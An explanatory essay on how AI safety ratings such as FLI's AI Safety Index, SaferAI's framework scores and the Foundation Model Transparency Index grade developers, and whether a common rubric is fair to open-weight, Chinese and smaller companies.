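# Rating open-weight, Chinese and smaller AI developers with a common safety rubric

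## How AI developers are graded on safety, and how they differ

AI safety ratings are published assessments of companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. An outside body, usually a non-profit or a university group, gathers evidence on how each company tests its models, limits their misuse and governs itself, and uses it to assign grades. Three of the more detailed ratings started in 2023 and 2024 and cover American, Chinese and European companies. Some of these companies offer their models as free downloads while others sell access to them, and some are far smaller than their rivals. People disagree about whether one set of criteria can treat such different companies fairly, and about what the grades mean if it cannot.

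A rating of this kind uses a rubric, a fixed list of criteria with rules for scoring each, which the rater applies to every developer. Each criterion is called an indicator, such as whether a company publishes a whistleblower policy or whether outside experts can test a model before its release. The rater combines the results into a single grade or number, called the composite score, which is usually what newspapers print. Someone has to decide how much each indicator counts toward that score, for example how much weight a whistleblower policy gets relative to a set of tests for dangerous capabilities.

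Many indicators concern a company's safety framework, which is its published policy on how it finds, measures and limits severe risks from its models, such as help with making a biological weapon. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that they tend to include a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the company has safeguards for it, a timetable for testing, and some form of internal and external oversight.

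The companies also differ in release strategy, which is whether they release a model's weights openly, offer the model through a hosted service, or do both. The weights, also called parameters, are the very large set of numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers the model only through its own service. Many companies have both kinds of model. OpenAI, for example, sells access to its flagship models and has also released the open-weight gpt-oss models. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the open-model ecosystem, draws on the gpt-oss documentation.

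### What three ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the widest scope. The institute (FLI) is a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and it released this fourth and latest edition in July 2026. FLI rated nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), governance and accountability (4), information sharing (10), and existential safety (4), which means preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

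FLI's staff collected company documents, benchmark results and press reports up to 3 June 2026. They also sent all nine companies a 35-question survey, which only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance then read the evidence, each in the domains closest to their own field, and gave every company a letter grade per domain. FLI set no fixed weights within a domain, so a reviewer could treat one indicator as decisive and disregard another. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the composite score.

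The reviewers graded domains, and the 37 indicators mainly organise what they read. The domains have equal weight, so the four indicators on existential safety together count as much as the ten on information sharing. Six of the nine companies got an F in existential safety. FLI keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a D reflects agreement among the reviewers or a split between a C and an F. Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that FLI has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent panel members share its concerns.

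The letters follow the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a C+ 2.3, a D- 0.7 and an F 0. Judging by the published numbers, a company gets the highest grade whose value its score reaches. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below a C+, so it gets a C on the scorecard, down from a C+ in the previous edition, although C+ still appears in one passage of FLI's text. By the same rule, xAI missed a D- by 0.05 points.

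| Company | Country | Release strategy | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Closed | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | US | Closed flagship, some open-weight models | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned, based in the UK | Closed flagship, some open-weight models | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | US | Formerly open-weight, frontier models now closed | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | Largely open-weight | 0.88 | D- |
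| Alibaba Cloud | China | Both open-weight and hosted models | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | US | Closed flagship, some older models open-weight | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | Open-weight | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | Largely open-weight | 0.33 | F |

The scores describe the companies as of early June. By late July, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to the public, Meta had released Muse Spark 1.1, and xAI had released Grok 4.5, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). (xAI now trades as SpaceXAI, the name used in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.) eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the scores do not certify how safely any individual model performs in use. The scores mostly reflect company conduct, and model behaviour counts only through the benchmarks in one of the six domains.

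SaferAI, a non-profit that researches AI risk management, has graded companies more narrowly, on the text of their safety frameworks alone. Its study covers the twelve companies that pledged at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish a framework and then did so. The 65 weighted criteria come from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and they fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. On each criterion, a company scores from 0%, if its framework never mentions the practice, to 100%. A promise to do something scores higher than a promise to consider it. SaferAI also published its reasoning for every score, so readers can check a score against the framework's text and dispute it, which FLI's confidential grades do not allow.

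Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, came third with 24%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low partly by design, because SaferAI based its standard on what older industries do, which is well above what any AI company does now. A company that copied the best existing practice of its peers on every criterion would score only 54%.

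Because SaferAI read only the companies' frameworks, its scores underrate careful companies with thin documents and overrate companies that don't follow through on well-written ones. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual accompanying report. The percentages are also somewhat old. SaferAI assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

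The third rating measures transparency, not safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (FMTI; Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025, is the index's third and latest edition. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, the model's properties and risks, and its distribution and effects on users. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history. The average was 41, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney shared last place with 14.

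A company earns an FMTI point by disclosing something, whatever the disclosure reveals. In the 2024 edition, several companies gained points by stating that they used no human labour to create their training data. A developer that fully describes weak safety tests could likewise outscore one that keeps rigorous tests secret. A company's effort in reporting also affects its score. The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices, and compiled the information themselves for the six of the 13 scored companies that did not. Wan and colleagues found that companies which prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Comparing scores across years is also risky. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, explains that the team changed the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy, which probably accounts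 for some of the 17-point fall in the average from 2024.

### Where the ratings disagree

FLI and SaferAI both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they agree less lower down the list. SaferAI puts Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%), while FLI puts Google DeepMind (2.01) well above Meta (1.32). AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, also gave Google DeepMind a much higher score (20%) than Meta (5%).

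Much of this disagreement comes from what each rater looked at. AI Lab Watch and FLI give credit for safety research, where Google DeepMind has a long record. SaferAI ignores research and rates the companies' safety frameworks. It found that Meta's describes threats more concretely, while Google DeepMind's relies on discretionary phrases. But the order of the two companies in SaferAI's study also depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Google DeepMind scored higher on treating risks (27% against 20%), and Meta scored higher on the other three dimensions. Equal weights put Meta ahead by less than one percentage point. If SaferAI had counted risk treatment double, Google DeepMind would have been ahead by about the same margin, 21.8% to 21.0%.

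Raters who share a rubric can still rank companies differently. For its safety-frameworks domain, FLI used SaferAI's indicators and consulted its evidence, but had its own reviewers assign the grades. They gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, the reverse of SaferAI's order. Both companies had updated their frameworks between the two ratings, which may explain some of the reversal. The gap is also small in both ratings, so the order of the two companies is weak evidence that one is better than the other.

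Raters are not always confident in their own numbers. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw his scorecard mostly as a collection of information. One commenter asked why the site then displayed so many numbers, and another asked what a score of 37% meant. Stein-Perlman answered that the numbers convey a lot of real information and are much better than nothing. That seems right for large gaps, such as the one between Anthropic and Mistral in FLI's table, but it is harder to defend for gaps of a few points.

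The FMTI differs most from the other two, as expected, because it measures disclosure. It places DeepSeek, with 32 points, in the same middle group as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whereas FLI gives Anthropic more than five times DeepSeek's score. Both the FMTI and FLI place xAI and Mistral near the bottom.

### Release strategy, country and size

In FLI's table, the four companies from outside the United States take four of the five lowest places. The same four are the ones that mainly publish their models' weights, so their low places could reflect open weights just as well as where they are based. DeepSeek is both Chinese and open-weight, and Mistral is European, largely open-weight and much smaller than the American leaders. None of the nine companies is Chinese and mainly closed, and none of the American ones still publishes the weights of its best models.

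The five American-owned companies average 1.78 and the other four average 0.64. Sorting the nine by release strategy produces the same two groups. So does sorting them by whether they have published a safety framework, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have one and the other four do not. The totals are therefore equally consistent with explanations based on a company's location, its release strategy or what it has done about safety.

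The classification of developers as open or closed is also unsettled. Wan and colleagues counted Meta's flagship model as open in 2025, but Midgard Finance's *AI Model Tracker*, a commercial table of models and their makers, records that Meta has since moved its frontier line off open weights. Wan and colleagues also left Mistral out of their group of open developers, although Mistral describes its models as open-weight. Moving Meta into the open group would change FLI's averages to 1.90 for closed developers and 0.77 for open ones. The gap would remain, but with so few companies, one company's product decision can shift a group average by more than a tenth of a point.

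A few comparisons weaken the idea that nationality, open weights or size alone explains a company's grade. xAI is American, well funded and keeps its flagship model closed, but it scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, so being American and keeping weights closed do not guarantee a decent grade. Alibaba is one of the largest companies in China and Z.ai is far smaller, yet they finished a hundredth of a point apart. Size could still matter, because Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute (FLI) survey and Alibaba did not, which may have offset a disadvantage of being smaller. Being Chinese may also help a company's grade in some ways and hurt it in others. In the previous edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), FLI observed that domestic regulation gives Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability than Western firms on some indicators.

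The FMTI includes some of the combinations that FLI's list lacks. Stanford CRFM reports that the five open-weight developers beat the eight closed ones overall and in every domain. Based on the published group averages, the open developers average about 50 and the closed ones about 35. But the lead comes entirely from IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, which average 81 and which FLI doesn't rate. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average 30, which is below the closed group. Publishing weights evidently neither prevents a company from being transparent nor makes it so. IBM and AI21 also sell mainly to other businesses, and business-focused companies score higher in general, so this comparison also confounds openness with business focus.

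Mistral told Axios that the approach used by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) penalises open-source efforts such as its own, since customers who download a model can build in the safety controls they need. FLI's reviewers attributed Mistral's low score to its lack of a safety framework, its poor results on safety benchmarks and a leadership that plays down severe risks. FLI wrote that the three Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment and owe little to their own safety leadership.

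Meta offers the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison of release strategies, since the company and country stay the same. Between FLI's last two editions, it rose from sixth place to fourth and from a D to a D+, around the time it stopped releasing its best models openly. But Meta also expanded its safety framework and ran more evaluations in those months, and FLI's reviewers credited it for both, so the effect of the change in release strategy is hard to isolate.

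## Three positions: one standard, adjusted scores, or separate scales

Mistral's complaint that FLI's approach penalises open-source work is part of a wider debate about how to rate different kinds of companies. Some people want one fixed standard for every developer. Others would keep a common rubric but allow for a developer's release strategy, legal system or size when interpreting evidence or awarding points. A third group would use separate rubrics for different kinds of developer, or drop the composite score. Few raters hold strictly to one of these views, and FLI combines a fixed standard with some adjustment.

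### One fixed standard

FLI gives its reviewers grading scales that describe absolute levels of performance, so that they expect the same of every company "regardless of company size or geography". A company's grade doesn't depend on how its rivals did, so all nine could fail. The main argument for grading this way is that if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the harm is the same whether the developer is small, is Chinese or releases open weights. On this view, a rating should measure how well a company controls the danger, and a company that does no testing controls it badly even if it has a good excuse.

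A common scale also allows comparisons between regions. FLI concluded from its latest results that inadequate safety is a global problem, because the three companies with failing grades come from the United States, China and France. With a separate scale for each region, nobody could compare those three grades. (The conclusion is right about the failing grades, but the American-owned companies still average well above the rest.)

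*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, SaferAI, 2025) holds AI companies to the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers chose this aspirational benchmark because regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. They also think AI companies may need to be more cautious than those industries were. Airlines and power stations could learn from accidents, but some AI harms could be irreversible or global, leaving little chance to do so.

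Grading companies against an outside standard can reveal a decline they all share, which grading them against each other would miss. Several companies' safety frameworks measure risk relative to what competitors have already released, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards together. FLI's reviewers made a similar complaint about promises to pause development that now depend on what competitors do.

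Defenders of a fixed standard also worry that every developer can point to something unusual about its situation, and that a rater who accepts one excuse has to consider the rest. Cohere's safety framework, for instance, leaves out nuclear risks and the risk of AI systems acting autonomously, on the grounds that research into them is methodologically immature. That may be true, but a company could say much the same about almost any severe risk that has not yet happened. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere no more than 10% on the criterion for justifying which risks it leaves out.

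Supporters of a single standard also argue that once one company has committed to a measure, such as hiring outside auditors, its rivals can no longer easily claim that the measure is impractical. This argument works best between companies with similar means. A commitment from Anthropic is decent evidence of what OpenAI could do, but much weaker evidence of what a laboratory with thirty staff could do.

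The bigger difficulty with a fixed standard is that the evidence may be better for some companies than for others. FLI relies mainly on public information and acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell a company with poor safety from one that merely discloses little. If some kinds of company disclose less for reasons unrelated to safety, they will get lower grades under the same standard.

### One rubric with adjustments

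Two developers might protect the public equally well by different means, only one of which produces public documents. People who favour adjusted scores want equal protection to earn equal credit, whatever its form, and this need not mean accepting less safety from any developer.

FLI makes an adjustment of this kind for Chinese companies by giving its reviewers a short briefing on Chinese regulation in each domain. The briefing covers national laws, local rules, technical standards, drafts and policy guidance. FLI worries that reviewers might otherwise bring assumptions from the United States and Europe, where companies largely govern themselves and publish their policies. It hopes the briefing will "reduce systematic bias in grading". The latest edition also summarises the European Union's code of practice for AI developers and new laws in California, New York and Illinois.

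The reviewers decide how to use this information. The legal summaries contain no thresholds or point values. FLI also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the briefing raised any Chinese company's grade, or by how much.

SaferAI's adjustments are easier to check. For its first ratings, in 2024, it read everything the companies had published, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models. Stelling and colleagues then restricted the evidence to safety frameworks, partly because companies vary greatly in how much they publish, which could favour the larger ones. On some criteria, they also let companies meet the same goal in different ways and count only the higher score. For example, a company that earned 25% for the rigour of its own testing and 100% for rigorous tests it commissioned from outsiders would receive 100%, rather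 than the 62.5% average.

Rules like this are compatible with a fixed standard. Stelling and colleagues wrote them down in advance, and any company can use either route, so no company needs an exception. The disagreement is over whether a rater should add points, or expect less, because of the kind of company being rated. A bonus for being small or for publishing weights would go to careful and careless developers alike.

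### Separate scales, or no total

People who build open models argued early for separate scales in AI. In October 2023, four authors criticised the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that releases its models openly. They argued that the index did not properly distinguish models from hosted services. In their account, a model is a research artefact that its makers create once, describe in a paper and release under a licence. A hosted service is a commercial product that a company maintains and governs through terms of service, and it may contain several models. They thought many of the index's questions, such as those about banning users, made sense only for hosted services. They wanted research projects judged "according to different criteria and along different axes".

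The critics' main example was BLOOM-Z, an open model from the international research collaboration BigScience. Their corrected scoring gave it 85%, while the highest official score in that edition was 54%. (An earlier version of the critique, in Lambert (2023), *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, put the figure at 87%.) The critics were not neutral, as they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had. Some of the gap came from what they regarded as plain mistakes. For example, the index's scorers marked BLOOM-Z down for not reporting who owned the computers used in the project, although the model's documentation linked to a paper with the answer. Mistakes like that call for more careful scoring, whether the rubric is common or separate.

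EleutherAI also complained about size, calling the index mostly a "pay-to-win game" in which a company gains points by hiring people to write a document for every item on the list, something independent researchers cannot do. Wan and colleagues found higher scores among companies that prepared their own reports, which fits this complaint.

The critics also objected to the total score, arguing that an average reduces a complicated picture to a single leaderboard and encourages companies to chase points. They preferred to work with developers on particular tools and policies. Lambert, one of the four, also worried about comparing open and closed models directly, because outsiders cannot verify most of what a company says about a closed model. Points given to open and closed models may therefore rest on evidence of very different quality.

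Open developers generally scored higher than closed ones in that first edition, which seems to count against the critics' claim that the index was biased against open developers. The critics replied that the true gap was even larger. Group averages cannot settle this, because an index can underrate a group that still scores higher.

### When a comparison is fair

Raters cannot observe a company's safety directly, so they use indicators of it. Psychologists have the same problem when they use questionnaires to measure attitudes or distress, and they call the condition for fair comparisons between groups measurement invariance. *Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) explains that the relationship between the test items and the underlying trait must not depend on a person's group or on the time of measurement. For AI ratings, this means that two equally safe developers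 should expect the same score, wherever they are based and however they release their models.

A simple version of the mathematics shows what can go wrong. Suppose that a developer's expected score on an indicator is

*score = a + b × safety*

where *a* is the score a developer would get with no safety at all, and *b* is the number of points that each unit of safety earns. Invariance requires *a* and *b* to be the same for every group. (The strictest version also requires the random error to be the same size.) If *a* is higher in one group, its members all get free points. If *b* is lower in one group, real improvements there earn less, and if *b* is zero, the indicator does not measure safety in that group at all.

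Suppose a hypothetical indicator awards up to 10 points for published accounts of safety testing. Developers A1 and A2 publish every test they run, so their scores match the quality of their testing. B1 and B2 report their tests privately to a regulator, and how much they publish depends on how many people they employ to write public documents. Each writer adds two points to the developer's score.

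| Developer | Real quality of testing | Document writers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 8 | Irrelevant | 8 |
| A2 | 4 | Irrelevant | 4 |
| B1 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| B2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Both groups have an average quality of 6, but group A scores 6 on average and group B scores 4. A rater who noticed this might add two points to every developer in group B. The averages would then match, but B2 would have 8 points and B1 only 4, although B1's testing is twice as good. B2 would also tie with A1. A separate scale for group B would not help if it used the same indicator, because B2 would still come first. The rater needs different evidence for group B, such as the regulator's records or independent tests of the models.

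The bonus would have worked if B1 and B2 had scored 6 and 2, each two points below its real quality. The indicator would then still measure safety in group B, and only *a* would differ. So before choosing a remedy, a rater has to know whether an indicator lowers some developers' scores by a fixed amount or measures something other than safety in them. Raters can't tell which is happening, if either is, from the gap in FLI's scores between the American-owned companies and the others.

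Van De Schoot and colleagues write that strict forms of invariance seldom hold and that researchers often compare groups anyway. They describe a study of soldiers who answered a questionnaire about post-traumatic stress before and after serving in Afghanistan or Iraq. The relationship between symptoms and answers had changed so much that comparing the two sets of scores was virtually impossible, and the researchers recommended treating them as measures of two different things. Other researchers accept partial invariance, where only some items work equally well in every group, or use statistical methods that tolerate small differences.

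Separate norms are another option. *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age*, a study of a children's intelligence test, mentions them as a possible response when a test does not work equally well across subgroups. Their drawback is that a score then describes how someone did relative to their own group. A government deciding whether to use a model would learn little from a rating of its maker as excellent for a small open-weight developer.

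The three positions rest on different guesses about how badly invariance fails. A single standard makes sense if the failures are small, and adjustments make sense if the failures affect only some indicators and raters can repair them. Separate scales become attractive if so many indicators fail that little of a common rubric is left. Nobody can test these guesses as psychologists would, because FLI rates only nine companies and has no independent measure of their safety, so raters have to argue the case one indicator at a time.

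### How other fields handle the problem

The most developed argument for separate scales comes from ratings of corporate governance, which aim to show investors how well companies protect their interests. In *The Elusive Quest For Global Governance Standards*, Bebchuk (2009) summarises a paper he wrote with Assaf Hamdani, which argues that a single worldwide rating is misguided because some companies have a controlling shareholder and others do not. One of their examples is the poison pill, a device companies use to fend off hostile takeovers. It matters a great deal to investors in a company with many small shareholders, but hardly at all when one person owns a majority of the shares, because a hostile takeover is then impossible. A single rating must therefore give the device too little weight for some companies or too much for others.

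Bebchuk and Hamdani would keep objective criteria, but they propose two rating systems, each with its own list, and choose between them according to who owns the company. Because most countries have both types of company, they would give each country two scores. A rater could likewise give two scores to developers such as OpenAI and Alibaba, which offer both open-weight and closed models.

Their argument is strongest where a difference between companies changes which protections can work. Release strategy seems to do this, since a developer cannot monitor how people use a model on their own computers. Size is a less clear case, because outside testing can expose a dangerous model from a company of any size, although a small company may find the testing harder to pay for.

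Research on legal systems provides the best-documented warning about comparisons of this sort. In 1998 four economists published an index that scored 49 countries on six legal rules protecting shareholders. Countries with English-style common law scored higher than countries with civil law, which relies more on written codes. Well over 100 later studies used the index. Spamann (2008), in *'Law and Finance' Revisited*, collected the legal data again for 46 of the countries. He worked with local lawyers and used 15 pages of instructions so that he coded each rule the same way in every country.

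He corrected 33 of the 46 scores. Errors were more common among civil-law countries (25 of 30) than common-law ones (8 of 16). The United States dropped from 5, the highest score in the sample, to 2, the lowest. The correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.53, and the advantage of common law disappeared.

Many of the mistakes were inconsistencies. Finland and the United States, for instance, both let companies choose a voting system that helps minority shareholders, without making it the default. The original index gave Finland a 0 and the United States a 1. Spamann could have justified either score, but not different scores for the same rule. He also tried reading the rules generously enough to keep the American score at 5. When he applied that reading to every country, common-law countries averaged 4.38 and civil-law countries 4.37.

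Spamann corrected the index by keeping its six rules, settling what they meant and applying them consistently, without giving civil-law countries a bonus or a separate scale. That supports a common standard, provided the rater has local expertise. Some of the index's creators then published a revision that adopted most of his corrections but also changed some definitions, and common-law countries again scored higher. One changed item concerned laws that let companies stop shareholders from selling shares before a meeting. A country now lost the point only if its law explicitly allowed this, not if the law allowed it by leaving companies free to write their own rules. Spamann objected that this rewarded the wording of a law over its effect. Someone rating AI developers faces a similar choice when deciding whether an indicator requires a particular document or the protection that the document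 is supposed to provide.

Company size has caused problems in ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters for investors. Researchers found that larger companies scored higher in one widely used database, and its owner, Refinitiv, later said it had minimised the problem. Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel (2023) tested the new scores in *Size bias in refinitiv ESG data* and found the bias was still there. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, *Size Bias in Refinitiv Datasets*, one extra unit of company size went with 5.8 more points, up from 3.5 in 2019. The three researchers proposed a correction factor to adjust scores directly for size.

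Large companies may score higher because they do more, so a link between size and score does not prove bias. The strength of the link also depends on the rater. *The influence of firm size on ESG score controlling for ratings agency* (2022) reports no significant relationship for many combinations of rating agency and industry. If so, part of the size effect comes from the raters' methods, and a correction that suits one rating could distort another. Refinitiv's experience is a reason to ask AI raters for evidence that their adjustments worked. FLI could provide some by having a second panel grade the Chinese companies without the briefing.

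### Where the positions part

For AI developers, the disagreement comes down to several narrower questions:

- If a criterion concerns something a developer does not do, should the rater give it zero, give it the point or drop the criterion?
- Does publishing a model's weights create enough danger to lower a safety score, or should it earn credit for openness?
- Which precautions can a developer take before an open-weight release, and can outsiders check them?
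- Should a test of whether a model avoids politically prohibited content count as a safety test?
- How should a rater compare company structures and whistleblower protections that depend on national law?
- How hard should a rater search in other languages before concluding that a developer has no policy?
- Should raters expect less from a developer with fewer resources, or only from one whose models pose less risk?
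- Which developers are similar enough, or dangerous enough, to belong in the same index?

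## Criteria that do not apply to developers who publish weights

An open-weight developer may have no answer to a rubric question for one of three reasons: the activity in question does not exist, publishing the weights made an answer impossible, or the developer withheld something it could have disclosed. A rubric that awards only zeros and ones gives a zero in each case, so the rater has to find out which reason applies before deciding whether the zero is fair.

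### Why an answer is missing

A criterion about how long a developer keeps users' conversations does not apply to a group that trains a model, posts the weights for download and offers no service of its own. The group has no conversations to keep, so the danger the criterion addresses, that private conversations might leak from the developer's servers, is absent.

Developers cannot report usage statistics for downloaded copies, because they cannot count queries that run on other people's computers. They can count downloads, but one download might serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. People do use these copies, with risks the developer can no longer observe, and a regulator might have good reasons to ask how many people use them and for what.

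An unpublished risk evaluation counts as silence, because a developer can test a model for dangerous capabilities before publishing its weights, just as it could before opening a service, and can publish the results. Wan and colleagues found that only four of the 13 companies in the 2025 FMTI evaluated their model's risks before release and reported the results at release. Two of the four, IBM and AI21 Labs, publish their weights. DeepSeek disclosed no risk evaluation and scored zero, and its release strategy does not excuse the omission.

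Some criteria, such as protecting weights against theft, are harder to classify. A developer that publishes its weights still has them to protect before their release, and it may have other models that it never releases. Eight companies earned the FMTI's point for such protection. Judging by the scores that Wan and colleagues published for each group of indicators, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba did not earn it, but IBM and AI21 did, so open-weight developers can evidently satisfy the indicator.

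Many open-weight developers also run services with their own users. Wan and colleagues found that all 13 companies in their index, including the five open-weight ones, had a mobile app, an API (an interface through which other software can query the model) or both. DeepSeek's privacy policy, for instance, describes collecting prompts, uploaded files and chat history. A question about data retention applies to DeepSeek's chat service but not to a copy of its model on someone else's server. A rater should therefore decide separately, for each way a developer offers its model, whether a criterion applies.

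### The dispute over BLOOM-Z

Developers that offer no service at all are easier to find among research projects such as BLOOM-Z. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave BLOOM-Z 53 points out of 100, one fewer than Meta, which came first. Critics writing for EleutherAI scored it at 85%.

EleutherAI counted more than ten questions that could not apply to BLOOM-Z, or to any research model released under a permissive licence. Some were about facts that nobody had, such as the number of people the model affected or the share of its applications in each market sector. Hugging Face, which the index treated as BLOOM-Z's developer, could have learned these facts only by secretly monitoring users, which EleutherAI thought would be a serious breach of trust and quite possibly infeasible.

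The critics also objected to more than ten questions that assumed the developer stored or sold user data. BLOOM-Z lost seven points on these, although the project did neither. It lost at least seven more on questions about who may use the model and how, which the critics said its licence already answered. These questions did apply to BLOOM-Z, but if the critics read the licence correctly, the developers had answered them in a different kind of document, which the scorers should have accepted.

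These objections explain only part of the gap between 53% and 85%. If ten questions were inapplicable and BLOOM-Z failed them all, dropping them would raise its score to 59%, and giving it full credit for them would raise it to 63%. Adding the seven user-data points and the seven licence points would bring the total to about 77%, assuming the groups don't overlap. The rest must come from other disagreements, such as whether the scorers overlooked information in the project's papers. Dropping inapplicable questions would be enough to raise the score to 85% only if there were about 38 of them among the 100.

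In a message that EleutherAI quotes, the index's team responded to the complaint about user data by saying that a developer would earn the points if it disclosed that it does not store or sell such data. The critics thought it unreasonable to penalise researchers for not disclaiming everything that someone might later hold against them, when the truth was obvious to everyone.

The team's answer has some force. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer stores nothing or just hasn't disclosed what it stores, and the developer could make this clear in one sentence. Users could then hold the developer accountable if the statement later proved false. What was obvious to the people who built BLOOM-Z may not have been obvious to a journalist or regulator reading the scores.

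But the answer works only if a developer knows about the questions and someone can reply. BLOOM-Z's paper has 19 authors, only 4 of whom worked at Hugging Face. The index's team did send its scores to the companies for comment, so Hugging Face could have objected, but it is unclear who could have made promises for the whole project. The answer also covers only activities that do not exist. If BLOOM-Z's makers had said they stored no user data, nobody would have learned from that how many people the model affected.

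The critics' ties to BLOOM-Z (three of the 19 authors were affiliated with EleutherAI) are a good reason to distrust the 85% figure, which depends on many small judgements about which documents count. These ties matter less for the argument about inapplicable questions, because anyone can check it by reading the questions.

In the earlier version of the critique that Lambert published, the critics objected to questions about the wages and locations of the people who prepare training data, which a developer could answer but perhaps should not. A large company can answer with figures for its contractors. A small group of named researchers did this work for BLOOM-Z, so answering would have meant publishing individuals' salaries.

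### What changed by 2025

The 2025 edition of the FMTI kept only 9 of its 100 indicators unchanged. Wan and colleagues removed several questions that EleutherAI had criticised, including those about market sectors and appeals by banned users. They also thank Lambert for reviewing the new indicators. As in 2024, they left out non-profit and academic developers, reasoning that the practices of such developers naturally differ from those of companies. A project like BLOOM-Z would therefore no longer qualify.

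One of the new questions asks for the main distribution channels "for which the developer has usage data". The same condition applies to two others, about how usage divides between consumers and businesses and which businesses use the model most. A company with both an API and downloadable weights can answer these questions for the API alone.

The scoring notes make many further allowances. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* prints the notes for all 100 indicators next to DeepSeek's results. By a count of those notes, a developer can earn the point on 27 indicators by saying that it does not have or do the thing in question. These include indicators on whistleblower policies, outside testing before release, rewards for finding flaws and tools for detecting AI-generated text. On six more, a developer can earn the point by saying that it lacks the information, though it sometimes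 must also explain why.

These allowances can give a developer a higher score for disclosing less. One indicator asks for the five most important outside products that use the model, and a developer can earn the point by stating that it has no access to figures on such products. DeepSeek instead published a list of outside products that work with its models, and it got zero because the list did not identify the top five.

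Other questions, including those on the amount of usage, usage by country and the number of people who use the developer's own products, have no such exception in their notes. The first of these requires the number of queries per month for each main distribution channel, which may be a site that only distributes weights. DeepSeek's page on one such site shows a download count, but this earned no point.

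Wan and colleagues write that they now give credit to a developer that says it lacks some information and names the party that would have to supply it. This rule works well for a company that rents its computers and would have to ask the owner how much energy they used, but badly for downloaded models, because no single party knows how much people use all the copies.

Publishing weights did not rule out a good score on the questions where open-weight companies might have expected to do worst. The FMTI has 12 indicators on usage data and on the model's users and impact. According to the published scores, the five open-weight companies earned 28% of the available points on these indicators, and the eight closed companies earned 26%. But IBM and AI21 earned 16 of the open group's 17 points, and DeepSeek and Alibaba earned none. IBM earned four of the five points for usage data, while also disclosing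 that it lacked key information about how its customers' users were using its models.

The FMTI measures disclosure, so it can reward a developer for admitting that it does nothing in some area, such as having no whistleblower policy, which is useful to know. A safety rating cannot use the same rule, because developers could then earn points by listing precautions they do not take. Its raters also need to check whether the danger disappears along with the activity. A developer that stores no user conversations cannot leak them, but users may still misuse a model whose developer does not monitor misuse.

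### How the scoring rule can decide the ranking

Consider a rubric with ten equally weighted criteria, three of which do not apply to an open-weight developer. The developer meets four of the remaining seven. A closed developer, to which all ten apply, meets five of them and scores 50%. A rater can treat the three inapplicable criteria in at least four ways:

| Treatment of the three criteria | Open-weight developer | Closed developer | Who leads |
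|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 4/10 = 40% | 50% | Closed |
| Drop them | 4/7 = 57% | 50% | Open-weight |
| Give full credit | 7/10 = 70% | 50% | Open-weight |
| Replace them with three equivalents, one of which the developer meets | 5/10 = 50% | 50% | Tie |

The open-weight developer's score ranges from 40% to 70% across the rows, although nothing about either developer changes. More generally, suppose that a rubric has *N* criteria, *k* of which do not apply to a developer, and that the developer meets *m* of the others. Its score is *m/N* if the rater counts the inapplicable criteria as failures, *m/(N − k)* if the rater drops them and *(m + k)/N* if the rater gives full credit for them. If the rater replaces them with *k* others and the developer meets *s* of these, the score is *(m + s)/N*.

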